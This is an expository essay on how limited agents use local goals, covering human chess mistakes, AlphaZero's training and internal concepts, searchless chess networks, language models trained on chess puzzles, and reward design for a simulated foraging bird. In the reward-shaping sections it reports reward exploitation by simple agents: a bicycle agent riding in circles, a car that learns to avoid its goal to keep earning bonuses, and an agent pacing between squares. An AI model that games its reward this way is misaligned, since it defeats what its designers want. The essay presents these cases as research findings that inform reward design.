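Players threw away the win in 6 per cent of decisions, about a quarter of the rate for random choice. The available winning moves averaged 26 plies from mate, and players took less than two seconds per move on average. They can't have searched that far in the time, so they probably relied on familiar patterns and nearer goals. Even so, when the other moves had the same results and distances from mate, players were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose a winning move that was 18 plies further from mate.

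Salant and Spenkuch then tested judgement separately from choice. They showed 3,966 online players up to 25 positions each, with one move highlighted, and asked whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. The error rate rose by about six percentage points for every ten plies of depth, and by almost eleven when they compared moves by the same piece in the same position. Differences between positions therefore don't explain the effect.

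Their explanation combines these errors with *satisficing*, Simon's term for taking the first option that seems good enough. In their model, a player considers moves one at a time, roughly estimates how good each one is, and plays the first whose estimate passes a threshold. Estimates of complex moves are noisier, so the player is more likely to reject a winning move if it is complex, and more likely to accept a losing one.

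The alternative is a player who estimates several moves and picks the highest. The two models make opposite predictions about what happens when one winning move becomes more complex:

- A satisficer is more likely to reject that move and go on to another, so the other winning moves gain.
- A maximiser is more likely to overrate that move by a wide margin, so the other winning moves lose.

Players chose the other winning moves more often, including in games with long time limits. The test rejected the hypothesis of maximising for more than 80 per cent of the 61,337 players who had each made at least a thousand decisions.

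Players might also avoid deep moves because they like to win quickly. Salant and Spenkuch looked at positions in which every winning move was more than 50 plies from mate, where players could hardly tell which was fastest, and found the same pattern. They also compared moves of equal depth but different width. Players chose the wider moves less often, even though those moves led to slightly shorter games because the loser had more chances to go wrong. A taste for quick wins should have made the wider moves more popular.

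A maximiser could produce the same pattern as a satisficer if players tend to notice simple moves and overlook complex ones, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The test assumes that complexity doesn't affect which moves a player considers, or in what order. But many players look first at checks, which are usually simple because they leave few replies. The evidence that people misjudge distant wins more often is stronger than the evidence about how they choose, because in the experiment the players judged a move already selected for them.

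Skill helps most when mate is far away. In their earlier paper, Salant and Spenkuch found that titled players made far fewer mistakes than untitled players only when even the simplest winning move was a long way from mate. Extra time also reduced titled players' mistakes more than untitled players'. The number of legal moves had almost no effect on mistakes once the researchers accounted for how many of those moves won, drew or lost, but replacing one losing move with a drawing move made mistakes about 14 per cent more frequent.

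## Chess programs that learn from the final result alone

Shannon chose the terms of his evaluation function himself, and Bratko and Michie wrote their endgame advice by hand. The company DeepMind built AlphaZero without such help. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program received the rules of chess and a score for each finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It received no information about piece values, development or king safety. After nine hours of training against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

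AlphaZero is the strongest case against the need for hand-made local goals. It beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### From results to a value for every position

AlphaZero contains a neural network, a large formula whose numbers, called weights, change during training. For any position the network produces an estimate v of the final result, between −1 and +1, and a probability p for each legal move. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training repeats a cycle:

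1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 800 simulations, using the current network.
2. When a game ends, the rules give the result z. The program labels positions from that game with z, as seen by the side to move.
3. It adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z, and to bring p closer to the share of the search that each move received.
4. It plays more games with the adjusted network.

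The adjustments reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where π is the list of search shares. The first term makes v a value function by moving it toward the average result of the program's own play. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win in 60 per cent of games, a draw in 20 per cent and a loss in 20 per cent, the average result is 0.4, and the squared error is smallest when v is also 0.4.

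The labels on opening positions are very noisy at first. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes training runs that began with a million positions from random games. But even between random players, a side with an extra queen should win more often than it loses, and an average over many games can reveal this. Once the network gives such positions a higher value, the search starts to choose moves that win queens. The results of those games then show which earlier positions allow a side to win a queen, and so useful estimates spread back toward the opening.

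The search is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation works as follows:

1. From the current position, the program follows a line of moves. At each turn it favours moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the network and few earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, it asks the network for v. If the game is over there, it uses the actual result.
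3. It adds this number to the average for every move on the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

During training the program then picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its number of visits. In matches it plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging works well with a network that makes mistakes because the errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the largest error up to the final choice.

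Like Shannon's program, AlphaZero stops most of its lines at unfinished positions and scores those positions. Checkmate affects the search directly only when a simulation reaches it.

### Choosing one step ahead

An agent with an exact value function needs to search only one step ahead. Suppose we label each position in the nine-step tree 1 if the win is still within reach and 0 if it isn't. At every fork on the right path, exactly one of the next two positions is labeled 1, so an agent that sees only one step ahead will win every time by moving to it.

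The same reasoning applies to a game with an opponent. Let V(s) be the exact value of position s for the side to move, and let s′ be the position the opponent faces after move a. Then

V(s) = max over a of −V(s′)

because whatever is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player. V(s′) already takes account of the best play by both sides from there on, so a deeper search would only return the same number. The player picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. In chess the player also needs some measure of progress, or it may wander among winning positions as in the bishop and knight ending.

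AlphaZero's values are only estimates, so search still improves its choices. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured this improvement using a 2020 version of AlphaZero. With 400 simulations per move, it had an Elo rating of 2470. When it only compared the values of the positions one move ahead, its rating was 1992. With a gap of 478 points, the stronger player should score about 94 per cent against the weaker one. The one-step version still solved 82 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for the version that searched.

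### Whether the final goal was enough

AlphaZero's success may mean that the final goal was enough without local goals, or that the program learned local guidance in training and depends on it when it plays, as any player with limited foresight does.

Versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training can help separate these readings, because they share the same rules, final goal and search method. McGrath and colleagues played such versions against each other at about one second per move. In 1,000 games from quiet openings, the version saved after 64,000 training steps won 76.6 per cent against the version saved after 32,000 steps and lost 1.2 per cent. The shared goal can't explain this gap. The later version had better estimates of values and moves.

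The second reading is therefore right about the program that chooses a move, though the first is right about what people had to supply. The training process could use the final result because it followed games to their end and averaged over millions of them. The playing program searches only part of the way to the end of a game, so it depends on the estimates that training produced.

In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program played a fifth of its games to the end. In the others it resigned when its expected score fell to 5 per cent or less, so some of the "final results" it learned from were forecasts by its own value function.

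### Familiar goals inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like a local goal, such as "keep the king safe", beyond its estimate of the result. They recorded the network's internal numbers for positions from human games, then fitted simple formulas, called probes, to predict familiar chess measures from those numbers. The measures included mobility, king safety and the other terms of Stockfish's hand-made evaluation function. The researchers separately tested how well such measures predicted v at different points in a million-step training run.

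| Training steps | What emerged |
| --- | --- |
| From about 16,000 | Material begins to predict the network's values |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network takes up standard opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict its values |
| About 128,000 | The weights of the pieces come close to the usual ones |

For the first 25,000 steps the network spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves. Within about 10,000 more steps it switched to pushing the king's pawn. In the position after both sides make that move, it briefly favoured both pushing the queen's pawn and bringing out the king's knight, but soon settled on the knight, a move that fits a beginner's rule no one had given it.

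The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared the stages by reviewing 100 games from each pairing before he saw the measurements. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material poorly and the 32,000-step version evaluated it well. He found the 64,000-step version better at king safety, and the 128,000-step version better still at assessing which attacks would succeed.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which pay off within a few moves, before it learned quiet positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that search depth explains this order. An untrained network considers all moves about equally likely, so its search is wide and shallow. As the network learns to discount poor moves, the same number of simulations looks further ahead and can find slower plans. Their evidence that tactics came first is slight. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the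 program gained 365 rating points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones.

The probes show that the network's internal numbers vary with the familiar measures, but not that the network uses those measures to choose moves. It may compute something else that usually accompanies them. The probes also can't reveal goals that people have never named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games.

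One of the probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. This suggests that the network works out at least one move ahead before it returns a value, so its evaluation is not entirely separate from search.

### Strong play without search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play without search. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained the network, which has 270 million weights, to predict these scores. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted score.

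In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people often resign losing positions that the network might have failed to win, that programs punish its occasional blunders more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Memory can't account for the network's skill, because it solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

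This network learned from labels produced by an engine that searches, not from final results alone, so the engine did the looking ahead before the game instead of during it. A tablebase is also calculated in advance, but its values are exact.

The network also played aimlessly in won positions, because Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced mate the same score of 100 per cent. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and nothing ensured that it would continue with that mate on the next move. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

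*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stronger network with a design fitted to the geometry of the board. Without search it rates 2466, compared with 2299 for the earlier network on the same scale, and it needs about a third of the computation. It too learned from games played by a searching program, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Search still makes such networks stronger, and versions of Leela that combined them with search won three tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

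In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) removed search from further training as well. They started from a Leela network, let it play itself by choosing moves directly, and rewarded it for wins and draws. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and the best version gained about 17 rating points. Because the starting network already imitated a search, the experiment doesn't show that a network could learn to play this well from results without any search.

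In their measurements, the starting network solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles with a mate in one, 92.6 per cent with a mate in three and 58.0 per cent with a mate in five. Its success rate falls gradually as the mate gets further away, whereas a fixed-depth search finds no mates beyond its depth limit.

Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy only to solve puzzles, which is a reasonable local goal for a chess player. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent, higher than that of any self-play version, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points.

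### Language models and feedback on each move

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried to teach chess to three small language models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) using 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model read a position and a list of the legal moves, reasoned in words and named a move. It made eight attempts at each position, and training reinforced those that scored better than the others.

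They compared two kinds of feedback. All-or-nothing feedback was 1 for the puzzle's best move and 0 for any other. Graded feedback was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' network. Both kinds applied to single moves, so the comparison did not test learning from the results of whole games. The graded version is a simple case of fitting a reward to a limited agent, which researchers have studied more directly with simulated foragers.

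Graded feedback usually worked better than all-or-nothing feedback, which failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. A likely reason is that when all eight attempts are wrong, they all score 0, so the training method has no way to rank them. Even the successful runs levelled off at solving 25 to 30 per cent of the test puzzles, while players rated 1800 solve about 66.5 per cent.

To look for the cause, Hwang and colleagues first trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's stronger model o3. This did not raise the ceiling, and Llama3.1-8B did worse than before. They also gave the original models a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models answered correctly even once. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models knew too little chess for this kind of training to help much. Their runs lasted only 150 steps, so longer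 training might have achieved more. Still, a score for each move is of limited use to a model that can't work out what the move does. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because its search used the exact rules to produce each new position.

In a later paper, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning again failed to raise a model's accuracy past a plateau, though it reduced illegal moves and eliminated false claims of checkmate. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) identified no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

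### What it takes to learn from results

AlphaZero needed 44 million games to turn final results into guidance for individual moves. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would take about 5,000 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and only 64 to train the network on them. Monroe and colleagues also report that generating games takes by far the most computation. They avoided this step by reusing games that Leela had already played.

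Chess makes this kind of learning unusually easy. The program can return to the starting position after every game, and it can try moves in its search without playing them in the game. The rules give every finished game a clear result. Silver and colleagues ended very long games and counted them as draws, so even those gave the program a result to learn from.

The guidance is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same training method works for both. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network falls toward amateur level even in Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

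The nine-step tree shows why it matters whether an agent can start again. If the agent with three steps of foresight can return to the root any number of times, and the win stays in the same place, it will find the win after 64 attempts on average. It can then record the positions that led there and use them as markers in later attempts, which an agent with only one attempt can't do.

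## A simulated forager that plans only a few steps ahead

A designer can sometimes guide an agent with less computation by changing its goal than by having it learn guidance from millions of games, as AlphaZero did. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether a designer should give an agent the designer's own goal, and experimented with a simulated bird that hunts for worms.

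### Two rewards instead of one

In reinforcement learning, one reward function usually does two jobs. It measures how well the agent has done, and it is also the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Sorg and colleagues gave each job its own function. The designer's reward measures success, while the agent plans with a reward of its own. The designer then has to solve this problem:

best agent's reward = the R that maximises E[ U(h) ]

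Here h is the history that results when the agent plans with reward R, and U(h) is the total of the designer's reward over that history. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning but might also reward it for capturing the opponent's queen, a local goal.

If the designer's own reward is among the candidates for R, the best candidate does at least as well as the designer's reward. The best candidate does better only if the agent is limited in some way, because an unlimited agent already finds the best behaviour for the designer's reward. Sorg compares this with evolution. Many people still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless, and Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this fear makes up for people's limited ability to tell snakes apart.

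### A worm beyond the search horizon

The bird lives in a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls between the rows make each row a dead-end corridor, so the bird can change corridors only at the left end. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The bird sees everything, including the worm, and the designer's reward is 1 for each worm the bird eats.

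The bird may have to look up to eight steps ahead to foresee a reward. Getting from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward counts on the eighth.

Before each action, the bird uses a model learned from experience to work out the rewards it could earn over the next d steps. It takes the first action of the best plan and breaks ties at random. If d is 3 and the worm is six moves away, no plan earns a reward, so the bird moves at random. The goal is not actionable, even though the bird wants the worm and knows where it is.

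Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not tried recently:

agent's reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

In this formula, c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, and a and b are weights. An action last taken one step ago gets no bonus, one taken two steps ago gets 0.5b, and one taken ten steps ago gets 0.9b. The bonus contains no information about the route to the worm, but it gives even a short-sighted bird a reason to prefer one action over another now, and it favours exploring the corridors over pacing back and forth.

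For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights. They then counted worms over 200,000 steps and averaged the results of 200 trials:

- At depth 0 the bonus made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random whatever its reward.
- From depth 8 it made no difference either, because the designer's reward already led to the best behaviour.
- At the depths between, it helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the designed reward did at least as well as a bird that had the designer's reward and looked two steps further ahead.

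With five possible actions at each step, looking two steps further ahead multiplies the number of possible plans by 25. Sorg and colleagues expect that with other kinds of limits, too, a designed reward will help most when the agent is neither helpless nor unlimited.

### When the bird cannot see the worm

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it noticed the worm only when both were on the same square. It also did not remember where it had looked since its last meal.

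| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Bird that acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with the designed reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited planner that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that pursued the designer's goal ate about 1/700 as many worms as the bird that acted at random. Sorg explains that the bird tended to get stuck exploring the same place because its model predicted that food might be nearby, and it couldn't account for having just checked there. The best designed reward put a weight of 0.989 on untried actions and 0.147 on eating, which was enough to drive the bird away from squares it had recently visited.

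The agent here was limited by its perception and memory, so looking further ahead would not have helped. The result shows that a correct final goal can be worse than no goal when the agent plans with poor information about its situation, but it doesn't directly support the claim about search horizons.

### Bonuses that leave the best plan unchanged

Extra rewards can also distract an agent. Sorg describes a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and received a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. It rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction.

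In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. The method is called *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a plan passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Counted from the start, with discounting, the bonuses are:

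- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line cancels the last term in the next. The total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and over d steps it is:

γ^d Φ(end) − Φ(start)

All plans from the same position share the same Φ(start), so it can't affect the choice between them. For a planner with unlimited foresight, the γ^d term shrinks toward zero as d grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses then add the same amount to every plan, so they don't change which plan is best.

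When a planner stops after d steps, the term γ^d Φ(end), which vanishes for an unlimited planner, remains and ranks the plans by where they end. The planner is in effect scoring the end position, as Shannon's chess program did with its evaluation function.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the same leftover term can also change which policy is best if learning stops at a finite horizon. If a task has end states, the designer can prevent this by giving them all a potential of zero.

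Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a limited planner will choose well. Suppose the bird is at the end of the top corridor and only has to reach a worm at the end of the bottom one. If Φ is minus the number of moves to the worm, a bird that looks one step ahead will take the shortest route there. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance, it will never leave, because its only way out starts with a move away from the worm. It would do better with no bonus, because it would then move at random and eventually reach the worm. With the straight-line potential, the bird must look at least five steps ahead to foresee a square closer to the worm than its own.

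*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared the same two kinds of potential in a program that learned to cross a small grid. A line of lava with a single gap lay between the program and its goal, and the program could see only nearby squares. It learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the task's own reward. The straight-line potential brought no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

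The rule about end states helps to explain the deaths. Lava ends the task, so its potential must be zero, while every other square short of the goal had a negative potential. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the program dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but the program had to learn this from individual steps.

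Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize going back. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two squares forever was worth about as much as reaching the goal.

A potential can also encode a series of local goals. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bases Φ on an ordered list of subgoals and the states the agent has already visited. The markers in the nine-step tree could work this way.

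### Rewards along the route

If shaping amounts to scoring end positions, a designer might do just as well with a good evaluation function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared the two approaches in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) and found that whether an evaluation function does as well depends on the planner's other limits.

If a planner calculates everything exactly up to its depth limit, no designed reward can beat the best way of scoring the positions where its search stops. This is because a deeper search can't improve on exact values for those positions, as in the nine-step tree. The bonus for untried actions helped in the first experiment because nobody had given the bird these exact values.

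Many planners also make errors within their search depth, because they estimate outcomes from samples. The researchers tested two planners of this kind in five-by-five mazes with eight pits that sent the agent back to the start if it fell in. The first sampled only two outcomes for each action, in a maze where one move in five failed. The second used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, in mazes where every move succeeded.

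In both cases, designed rewards beat end-position scores at the reported depths and led to nearly the best possible behaviour. A few sampled falls into a pit can make a good route look bad. A general reward can offset such errors where they arise by favouring particular steps along the way, whereas an end-position score is the same for all routes to the same square.

With exact end values, the first planner did better searching one step ahead than three. The end values already made the extra search unnecessary, and each extra step of sampling added errors.

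### Information gained and physical position

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a way to predict which bonuses will help an agent that is still learning about its world. They treat what the agent has learned as part of its state, then split the value of being in state s after history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. The bracketed part is the value of the information it has gathered, and the last term is the value of its physical position, judged by what it knew at the start. Both values assume that the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

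In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. The weed is usually the best food in the area, but one time in ten a nearby bush is better. Crossing to the bush uses energy and may leave the caterpillar in a worse position, but the caterpillar gains information that could benefit it for the rest of its life.

A bonus for getting closer to a known goal signals the value of position, while a bonus for new experiences signals the value of information. The bird's bonus for untried actions looks like a signal of information, and it did help the bird find out where the worm was when the bird couldn't see it. In the first experiment, the bird could already see the worm, so the bonus helped mainly by bringing the bird close enough to plan a path to it.

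A bonus causes problems when it tracks something that has neither kind of value. An agent rewarded for observations it can't predict may sit in front of a television that changes channels at random, because each new picture is a surprise, even though none helps it earn more. If the agent is instead rewarded for avoiding surprise, it may stare at a blank wall.

Lidayan and colleagues also tested bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. The car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses a point for every time step until it reaches the goal or the attempt ends after 200 steps. They tried three bonuses:

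1. A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley made the car climb higher early in training. Later it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal would stop the bonuses.
2. A potential based on the car's current distance removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning. The car may have lost too much of the bonus each time it rolled back to gain momentum.
3. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over training, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner, and the car did not exploit it.

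The third potential measures what the car has learned to do, so rolling back does not lower it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential of this kind, which never falls and has an upper limit, eventually leaves the agent's best policy almost unchanged.

Preventing an agent from exploiting a bonus can make the bonus less useful. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several earlier methods of preventing exploitation in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None of the agents trained with these methods did better than one that received the original exploration bonus. The researchers then developed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and this method did better than the original bonus.

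### A bonus made for another horizon

A bonus fitted to one planning depth may mislead an agent that plans to a different depth. Sorg and colleagues chose new weights for every depth, so their first experiment doesn't show how well a reward made for one depth works at another. With the weights from the second experiment, a bird that could see the worm and plan eight steps ahead would earn up to 0.989 for a long-neglected action but only 0.147 for a worm, so it would probably pass up many worms that it could easily reach.

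Potential-based bonuses limit how much a planner can lose, but mainly if it looks far ahead. Lidayan and colleagues show that a k-step planner loses at most 2γ^k Φmax over those k steps compared with the best k-step plan, where Φmax is the largest absolute value of the potential. With γ at 0.99 and Φmax at 1, the limit is 0.013 for a 500-step planner. For a three-step planner, it is 1.94, which is more than the value of a worm, so the guarantee offers little protection.

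Sorg's thesis has a clear case of the best reward reversing, though there the horizon is the length of the agent's life, not its search depth. The agent learns by trial and error in a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. For the designer, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it carries a worm to the water without eating it. Sorg searched for the best agent's reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

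- In lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward made worms very attractive and fish very costly, the opposite of the designer's ranking.
- From 26,000 steps, the best reward made fish attractive and worms costly.
- An agent whose reward kept the designer's ranking did not switch to fishing until about 40,000 steps.

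If a designer expected the agent to live for 25,000 steps and it lived for 50,000, the agent would therefore keep eating worms when it could be fishing.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) raises a similar concern about new environments. A designer usually checks a reward against a few situations, and it may lead to bad behaviour in others. The paper proposes that the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

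Some rewards made for one environment do work in another. In two further experiments, Sorg and colleagues penalised the bird for entering places where its model made poor predictions. The first grid had a dark room in which the bird could not tell where it was, and the second had a fan that blew it away from the worm. In the windy grid, the bird ate 0.078 worms per step with the reward made for the dark room, 0.081 with a reward made for the windy grid, and 0.034 with the designer's own reward. However, the two grids were small and similar, and the bird's planning depth was the same in both.

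Another option is to keep adjusting the agent's reward while it acts. Sorg developed a method that does this using the designer's reward as feedback. The agent's reward could then adapt if the agent's search depth changed, provided the agent received the designer's reward often enough to show which adjustments helped.

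## How much of a goal must be known at each step

The bird in the first foraging experiment can always see the worm, but it doesn't need to for many of its moves. After it eats a worm at the end of the middle corridor, it has to walk back to the left end before it matters whether the next worm is in the corridor above or the one below.

An office gives simpler numbers. A corridor leads to a junction between two rooms, and each room has four desks. One of the eight desks is the target, and all are equally likely. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the possibilities, so it takes 3 bits to get from eight desks to one. The agent needs these bits at different times:

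- In the corridor it needs 0 bits, because it walks forward whichever desk is the target.
- At the junction it needs 1 bit, to turn left or right.
- Inside the room it needs 2 bits, to pick one of four desks.

Suppose the agent can't leave a room after entering it and can try only one desk. How much the agent gains from learning something at the junction depends on what it can learn later. The table gives the agent's chance of success with and without a sign in the correct room that shows which desk is the target.

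| What the agent learns at the junction | With a sign in the room | Without a sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| The room | 1 | 1/4 |
| The desk | 1 | 1 |

With the sign, learning the room is worth 1/2 by the value-of-information formula, and learning the exact desk adds nothing. Without the sign, the junction is the last place where the agent can learn which desk it wants, and learning this raises its probability of reaching that desk from 1/4 to 1.

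Learning the target in the corridor doesn't help if signs further on will show both the room and the desk. Even an agent that can plan all the way to the desks would walk forward whatever the target was. At the first fork of the nine-step tree, by contrast, short foresight kept the agent from using the goal.

### Measuring goal information

Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, turned this kind of count into a general measure. *Relevant goal information* is the least an agent must know about its goal, in bits, to act well in a given state. They calculate the information that an agent's action carries about its goal:

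I(G; A | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, G)

Here G is the goal, A is the action, s is the present state and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the action without knowing the goal, and the last term is how uncertain the observer is after learning it. At the junction, half the possible targets require a left turn, so the first term is 1, the last is 0 and the result is 1 bit. In the corridor both terms are 0. An agent that turns at random also scores 0, because knowing its goal doesn't help predict its turn.

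Several policies, or rules for choosing actions, may reach the goals equally well while using different amounts of goal information. If going north suits every goal and going east suits only some of them, an agent that always goes north can ignore its goal for that step. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore search for the policy that minimises

I(G; A | S) − β E[U]

where S is the state, which varies as the agent moves, E[U] is the expected reward and β sets how much reward counts against information. As β grows, the policy approaches the best possible performance, and the information it still uses is the minimum for that performance.

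The measure was applied to a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and any free cell in a room could be its goal. It generally needed more goal information in the middle of a room than near the walls, because the goal could lie in any direction. It often needed less in a doorway than just beside it, because only two moves are useful there. It needed the most in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, where paths to different doorways cross. With half the information that the best policy used, the agent could still achieve close to 90 per cent of the best performance.

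*Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) found that the agent in a similar grid needed 9.4 bits to identify its goal but used only 1.06 bits per step on average. With four possible moves, it could never use more than 2 bits in one step. The agent still has to store the other bits or be able to look them up, so it saves only the working memory it uses to choose a move. Its movements also became more uniform, and it tended to stay on lines that ran straight to a doorway.

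### Subgoals where new information is needed

Two places may call for the same amount of goal information, yet in one of them the agent may already have used that information on the way there. Van Dijk and colleagues measure the new part as

H(G | earlier actions, s) − H(G | earlier actions and present action, s)

The amount of a goal that must be known at each step is how much an observer learns about the goal from the present action, beyond what earlier actions revealed. In the office, an observer who watches the agent walk down the corridor still has eight possible desks, or 3 bits of uncertainty. When the agent turns, four desks remain, or 2 bits, so the agent has used 1 new bit. Its choice among those four desks uses the other 2 bits.

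In the six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues averaged the measure over sequences of up to five steps. The need for new information was greatest at doorways and corners. They compare this with a bee that first considers only which patch of its habitat to visit and considers individual food sources once it arrives.

They propose that an agent achieves a subgoal when a new part of the goal starts to guide its actions. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, use this idea to find subgoals automatically:

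1. Take a set of tasks in the same environment that differ only in their goals.
2. Find the states where the agent has to consider new goal information to choose its next action.
3. Treat those states as subgoals.
4. Use them to build a policy with two levels, in which the agent can choose a whole course of action, called an option, as if it were a single step.

One answer to the question of goal granularity is therefore to divide the route at the points where the agent needs a new part of the goal. In the office, these points would be the junction and the entrance to the room. They depend on which goals are possible. If the target were always in the left-hand room, the agent would need no new information at the junction.

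The divisions don't depend on how far ahead the agent can see. The corridor could be a hundred steps long and contain no subgoals of this kind, but an agent with three steps of foresight might still need nearer goals to get through it. The measure describes the information that a good policy uses once it has been computed.

Other researchers had identified doorways as subgoals by counting how often an agent visits each state or by analysing the map as a network. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that their definition needs fewer assumptions about what makes a good subgoal. Their 2010 experiments show where new information matters, but do not test whether an agent learns faster with their subgoals than with those found by the earlier methods.

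### Goals as groups of equivalent experiences

An agent may know everything it needs about a goal and still be unable to pursue it, because its present behaviour is too different from what the goal requires. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) develops a theory of goals for agents with this limitation.

An experience here is a sequence of observations and actions. A policy makes some experiences more likely than others, and a goal ranks these patterns of likelihood. Patterns that the goal ranks equally form a class called a *telic state*, from the Greek *telos* ("end"). For example, if someone only wants to walk to the park, all six possible routes belong to one class. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't.

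Amir and colleagues argue that in a chess opening, the goals of developing the pieces and controlling the centre probably divide a player's options more usefully than the goal of checkmate does, because players can plan only a few moves ahead.

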